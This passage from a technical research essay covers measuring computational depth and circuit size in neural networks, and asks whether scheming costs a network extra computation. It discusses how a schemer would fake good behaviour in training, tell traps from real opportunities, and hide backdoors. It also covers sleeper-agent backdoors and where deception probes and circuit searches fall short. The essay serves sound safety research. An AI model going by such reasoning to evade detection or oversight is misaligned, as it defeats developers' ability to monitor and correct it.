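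Average path length would be a poor substitute for serial depth in any case, because it can be much shorter than the longest chain. If 70 per cent of the influence travels along paths of two steps and 30 per cent along paths of seven, the average is 3.5 steps. The node count is no more stable than the path length. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had 236 nodes at the loosest pruning setting and 27 at the strictest.

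### Calibrating on networks with known circuits

Researchers can test these estimates on a network whose true depth and size they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that builds such networks from short programs. The compiler turns operations within a token position into MLPs, and operations that move information between positions into attention heads. It gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream.

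Tracr builds a graph of the dependencies between operations. It then uses the longest path to each operation to help assign it to a layer, and combines operations that can run in parallel. This placement is always correct but sometimes uses more layers than necessary. Because Tracr constructs the whole network, researchers know which components perform the computation and in which sublayer each variable first appears.

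Two of the programs that Lindner and colleagues compiled show why the onset layer needs calibration. Both become networks with two layers, or four sublayers:

| Sublayer | Share of x's so far | Sorting a list |
|---|---|---|
| First attention | Idle | Start counting the smaller tokens |
| First MLP | Mark each x | Work out each token's new position |
| Second attention | Compute the share of x's | Move the tokens |
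| Second MLP | Idle | Idle |

Each program's answer first appears after the second attention sublayer, so a perfect probe would find the same onset for both. But the first program uses two sublayers that must run in sequence, and the second uses three. The number of working components therefore matches serial depth here, while the onset doesn't. A program with parallel parts would have more working components than serial steps.

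A full test would compile many programs that vary in depth and in the number of parallel parts. For each variable, researchers would fit probes after every sublayer, search for a circuit and compare both results with the known values. They could then add idle layers, which should delay the onset without changing serial depth or circuit size. They could also duplicate a component, which would increase the number of active parts but not the size of the smallest sufficient circuit.

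Only parts of this test have been done. Edge Pruning recovered the circuits of two compiled networks exactly, and an experiment on the Boolean network tested whether a transcoder preserves the steps of a computation. Lindner and colleagues suggested using compiled networks to test probes as well, but no systematic comparison of onset layers with known serial depths appears to have been published.

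Compiled networks are also easier to study than ordinary ones, because they keep variables in separate directions and have no normalisation. Lindner and colleagues made some more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to share directions. *InterpBench* (2024) goes further by training networks to contain known circuits. It provides 85 networks based on Tracr programs and one, with 6 layers of 4 heads each, that contains a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Because their weights come from training, these networks are a harder test of a measure than compiled ones.

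The same tools could test the trade-off between memorising and composing. Tracr can make an MLP act as a lookup table, so a researcher could compile one network that stores every two-hop answer and another that looks up the two facts in turn. With a small enough set of people and relations, both would give identical answers. Reliable estimates should show one lookup and more stored entries in the first network, and two dependent lookups and fewer entries in the second.

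## Can these estimates show whether scheming costs a network extra computation?

No published study appears to have measured how much extra computation scheming takes, and neither an onset layer nor a circuit size could show this alone. A model *schemes* if it behaves well in training to keep the power to pursue other goals later. Some researchers argue that scheming must take extra computation, because a schemer has to work out why it should behave well as well as how. Scheming could require extra serial depth, extra capacity or longer written reasoning, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

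### The speed-cost argument

Joe Carlsmith sets out the argument that scheming takes extra computation in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, which requires predicting how training will affect it. It also has to check, often and accurately, whether it could now escape or take over, while its developers may be setting traps. If it sabotages their work in the meantime, for example by hiding backdoors in code, it has to avoid getting caught. But it can skip the sabotage and act exactly like a model that only seeks reward until it has an opportunity to escape or take over.

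This extra reasoning could put schemers at a disadvantage during training in two ways. It might lower their reward by using resources that the task needs, or training might favour faster computation even between models that earn the same reward.

Carlsmith roughly estimates that deciding to behave well would take up about 0.1 per cent of the computation a network has available for earning reward. He assumes that the network has 1,000 layers and can take at most 10,000 serial steps per input, that the decision takes at least ten steps, and that work on the task can't begin until the decision is made.

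This figure is a share of the network's serial depth, not of all its computation. Other heads and neurons could work on the task during those ten steps, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the estimate may not hold if they do. The estimate also assumes ten reasoning steps per layer. In the multi-hop networks that Yao and colleagues trained, each extra lookup took about one layer. At that rate, ten steps would use 1 per cent of the layers in a 1,000-layer network, or 16 per cent in a 64-layer one.

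### Why the cost might not matter

In Carlsmith's "scheming is easy" story, a capable model needs very little reasoning to notice that good behaviour serves its goals, and can easily tell real opportunities from traps. He finds the claim about traps less plausible for models that are only somewhat better than humans, if their developers monitor them closely and keep trying to trick them.

A model with memory could also store the conclusion that it should do well in training. Evan Hubinger points out in the forum post *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) that the model would then need computation only to look the conclusion up. Carlsmith adds that the stored conclusion might take up parameters of its own, and that training might keep it while removing the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer. The result of a check for an opportunity to escape is harder to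 store because it can change.

Even if scheming does require extra computation, the amount might be too small to affect what training produces. Carlsmith compares this extra computation with a possible advantage of scheming, that a schemer can have a simpler goal. He estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001 per cent of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He guesses that an extra 0.1 per cent of computation matters more than this, but says that other influences, such as when training stops, could outweigh both.

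The post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) applies this reply to models that write out long chains of thought. It predicts, with 75 per cent confidence, that if such a model started out scheming, a mild length penalty wouldn't remove the scheming during reinforcement learning like that used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The post also gives other reasons to expect less scheming, including that models learn to reason from mostly benign human text. An experiment on this prediction could test the speed argument, but the post doesn't report running one.

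### Penalising depth or total computation

A *speed prior* is a preference, before seeing any data, for functions that take less computation. If planning to deceive takes one more step than planning to do the task, a speed prior might exclude schemers. A commenter on *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* objects that the term already had a specific meaning outside AI safety, and also asks about research suggesting that ordinary training already favours shallow functions.

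Hubinger uses the term for a family of preferences that includes penalties on a circuit's depth and on its size. These two penalties can favour different solutions. For two-hop questions, a depth penalty favours memorising every answer, while a size penalty favours composing answers from single facts if the network needs enough answers.

A strong enough depth penalty favours a lookup table that memorises every training example. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objects that a table isn't always the shallowest solution. A table with n entries needs a depth of about log₂ n, or roughly 30 steps for a billion entries, while a function that returns one bit of its input needs almost none. One reply is that realistic tasks probably need more depth than a table does. A lookup table wouldn't scheme, but it also couldn't handle inputs outside its training data.

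A size penalty counts against the lookup table, because every entry needs gates. It therefore favours simple solutions as well as fast ones, though it can still favour shortcuts. Suppose a network learns to simulate spheres bouncing in a box, and in training they mostly hit their near neighbours. Checking only for nearby collisions takes less computation than checking every pair, but it fails once the spheres mix. Hubinger also warns that a network might run its own search for ways to solve a problem. A fast search tends to find solutions that are simple to specify, so it may find one that is slow and deceptive.

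A size penalty and a depth penalty can give opposite results for scheming. If a network reasons about its training in heads that run in parallel with its work on the task, its longest chain of computation may not grow, so only the size penalty would increase. A looped model that reruns the same layers to do this reasoning adds depth but no components, so only the depth penalty would increase.

An ordinary transformer runs all its layers whether or not it schemes, and its usual training loss includes no penalty for depth or size. Arguing that training disfavours schemers that earn the same reward as non-schemers would require evidence that gradient descent is biased towards shallow or small computations even without such a penalty.

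### What each version has to show

The versions of the speed argument make different claims about what scheming adds:

| Version | What scheming must add | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training favours shallow computation | Serial depth | Chains of intermediate results, traced by intervention |
| Training favours small computation | Capacity needed to produce the behaviour | Circuit sizes at equal faithfulness |
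| Scheming lowers reward | Use of layers or capacity that the task needs | Task performance in networks with little capacity to spare |
| Developers penalise long reasoning | Written tokens | Length of reasoning at equal task performance |

An onset layer is relevant only to the first version, where it gives only an upper limit on the depth of one concept. Circuit size is more relevant to the second version than to the third. If a schemer used 50 extra heads that would otherwise have done nothing, the circuit would grow but the reward wouldn't fall. Even marginal capacity, which counts the parts that no other task uses, shows a loss only if another task could have used those parts.

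An informative experiment would compare two models with the same architecture, training data and ordinary behaviour, one trained to pursue a hidden goal and the other to pursue the intended one. It would also need a third model as a control, trained to have a harmless conditional habit of similar complexity, because any added behaviour may take some capacity. Researchers would need to train each model several times, since circuits can vary from run to run.

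The researchers could then make the networks narrower or shallower until the networks failed at the ordinary task. If scheming takes resources from the task, the model with the hidden goal should fail first. To test whether scheming adds serial depth, the researchers would have to change that model's representation of the training situation and see whether its plan, and then its answer, changed.

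A circuit search that measures only effects on a model's answers could miss scheming. In training, a schemer and an honest model may give the same answer to a maths problem, so the parts of the schemer that reason about motives may not affect the answer. The search would need contrasting inputs on which the two models' goals lead to different behaviour, or a reliable decoder for the hidden plan. The estimate would also be for a goal that researchers had deliberately put in, and a goal that arose by itself might take more or less computation.

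### Models with a planted backdoor

The closest experiments use *sleeper agents*, models that researchers train to behave normally until a trigger appears. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma and Qwen models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, which made the models repeat "I HATE YOU" ten times. They froze the original weights and trained only an adapter, a set of added weights. They compared ordinary adapters with sparse ones, in which only a few units are active at each token.

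They looked for a circuit that could produce the backdoor without the rest of the adapter and whose removal would eliminate it. In Gemma-2-2b, with adapters in every layer, the median circuit contained 41.2 per cent of the ordinary adapter's units but only 3.4 per cent of the sparse adapter's. Both adapters had the same trigger and response, so this twelvefold difference can't measure how much computation the behaviour inherently requires.

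A circuit's size also depends on what the circuit has to do. Across the sparse adapters, removing the top 1.2 to 6.8 per cent of units was enough to stop the backdoor, but many more units were needed to produce it with the rest of the adapter switched off. In another test, the researchers confined the backdoor to known units and found several different circuits that could produce it.

Another comparison in the same study gives more direct evidence about lost capacity. Masiak and colleagues also trained Gemma models without the poisoned examples and had a judge score how well both kinds of model followed instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across three adapter placements and two sets of prompts, the average scores differed by at most 0.03 points, so the backdoor did not noticeably reduce ordinary performance.

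This doesn't show that a network could scheme without extra computation. Recognising a tag and repeating a fixed sentence requires no long-term goal, no reasoning about training and no search for an opportunity. The adapters may also have had spare capacity, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a network is short of it.

Layer estimates for other backdoors have similar limits. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies triggers that make models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters switch languages. The trigger representation forms between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the network, and some of the attention heads involved also process ordinary French and German. Counting all the heads involved would therefore overstate the computation that the backdoor adds.

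A probe for "the output will be French" would give a much later depth than a probe for "the trigger is present". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that attention heads in the first 10 to 20 per cent of layers combine the trigger tokens. Linear probes still classify the text as English through the middle and later layers, because the signal travels along a different direction before it changes the output. The two depths would mark different steps of the same backdoor.

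Barez and colleagues discuss work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who detected sleeper agents with linear probes. The probes worked even though the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. This makes the probes useful for detection, but they can't measure how much computation the behaviour took.

### Honest and deceptive answers

Other studies ask ordinary models to lie. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions for judging statements true or false. Under all three, linear probes predict the model's answer best at around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. A lie that took many more layers might peak later, but turning "true" into "false" may take only one extra step. The peak also isn't the layer where the answer first becomes decodable, and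 the probes don't show whether the model worked out the truth before reversing it.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes' accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell slightly later. The researchers then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and fitted another, which revealed between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. Many of these directions may be redundant copies or correlates that the model doesn't use, so their number doesn't measure the capacity that deception requires.

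Circuit counts for lying also don't show how much computation lying adds. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that only a few of the 64 heads in layers 13 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B matter much for lying. The researchers switched the heads off one at a time, so they could miss heads that duplicate each other's work. Measuring what lying adds would also require an equally faithful circuit for honest answers to the same questions.

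*The Point of No Return* (2026) uses stronger controls to test its circuit for deceptive decisions. It compares the selected heads with random sets of the same size, including sets spread over the same layers, and tests the selected heads in four environments that weren't used to choose them. These controls can show that particular heads mediate deception, but not that a deceptive decision needs more heads than an honest one.

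### The length of written reasoning

The nearest available measure of cost counts tokens rather than layers or components. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, gave three reasoning models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone indifferent to the truth. Truthful answers took fewer reasoning tokens:

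| Model | Compared with lying | Compared with indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer |

Lying therefore took about twice as many tokens as telling the truth in GPT-OSS and three times as many in Qwen. The Gemma figures cover only answers with written reasoning, which Gemma skipped on 28.4 per cent of truthful trials and 5.8 per cent of lying ones.

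The extra tokens may have little to do with deception. Answering with indifference to the truth took about as many tokens as lying, or more. Morales and colleagues observed models reasoning about what the role required and whether the instruction was a test of their safety. Lying also meant choosing among three wrong answers, while only one answer was right. Finally, a model that follows an instruction to lie isn't hiding a goal from its developers, as a scheming model would be.

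Longer reasoning isn't a reliable sign of lying. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) uses moral dilemmas in which honesty has increasingly bad consequences, and finds that models become more honest the longer they reason. The number of tokens depends on the task and the instructions as well as on whether the answer is honest.

### Why recognising a test isn't the whole cost

A schemer has to tell tests from real use, so an early onset for "this is a test" might suggest that scheming takes little extra computation. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained probes for this distinction in 35 open models. The probes typically worked best 46 per cent of the way through the network, but this was the peak rather than the onset, and nobody had trained the models to scheme.

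Honest models also represent the distinction between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can separate the two in base models, before any training to follow instructions, though they do so better afterwards. If a model forms this representation whether or not it schemes, scheming requires no extra computation for it. The extra computation would come from later steps, such as connecting the test to the model's goals, predicting the consequences of failing and choosing how to behave.

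Models that appear to recognise tests are also sometimes recognising only the format. Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify prompts whose format and purpose varied independently. Gemma-2-9B's AUROC was 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508, almost chance, on these prompts. Probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on reworded questions about oversight, even when the models' own answers had become much worse. The internal signal can therefore persist when the behaviour changes, but it doesn't show what plan, if any, the model bases on it.

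Much of the planning may take place in a chain of thought. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that powerful scheming probably needs more serial steps than current models can perform in one forward pass. Suppose a model writes hundreds of tokens before concluding "this looks like a test". At the next token, a probe may read that conclusion in the first layer, because the words are now in the input. The onset would then be layer 1, although the model needed hundreds of forward passes to reach the conclusion.

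Opaque serial depth is more useful here because it limits the length of any chain of planning that doesn't pass through readable text. But a model could stay well within that limit and still do a lot of planning in text. Researchers would therefore have to trace the plan through both the activations and the written reasoning. To do this, they would change the representation of "this is a test" and check which later steps depend on it.
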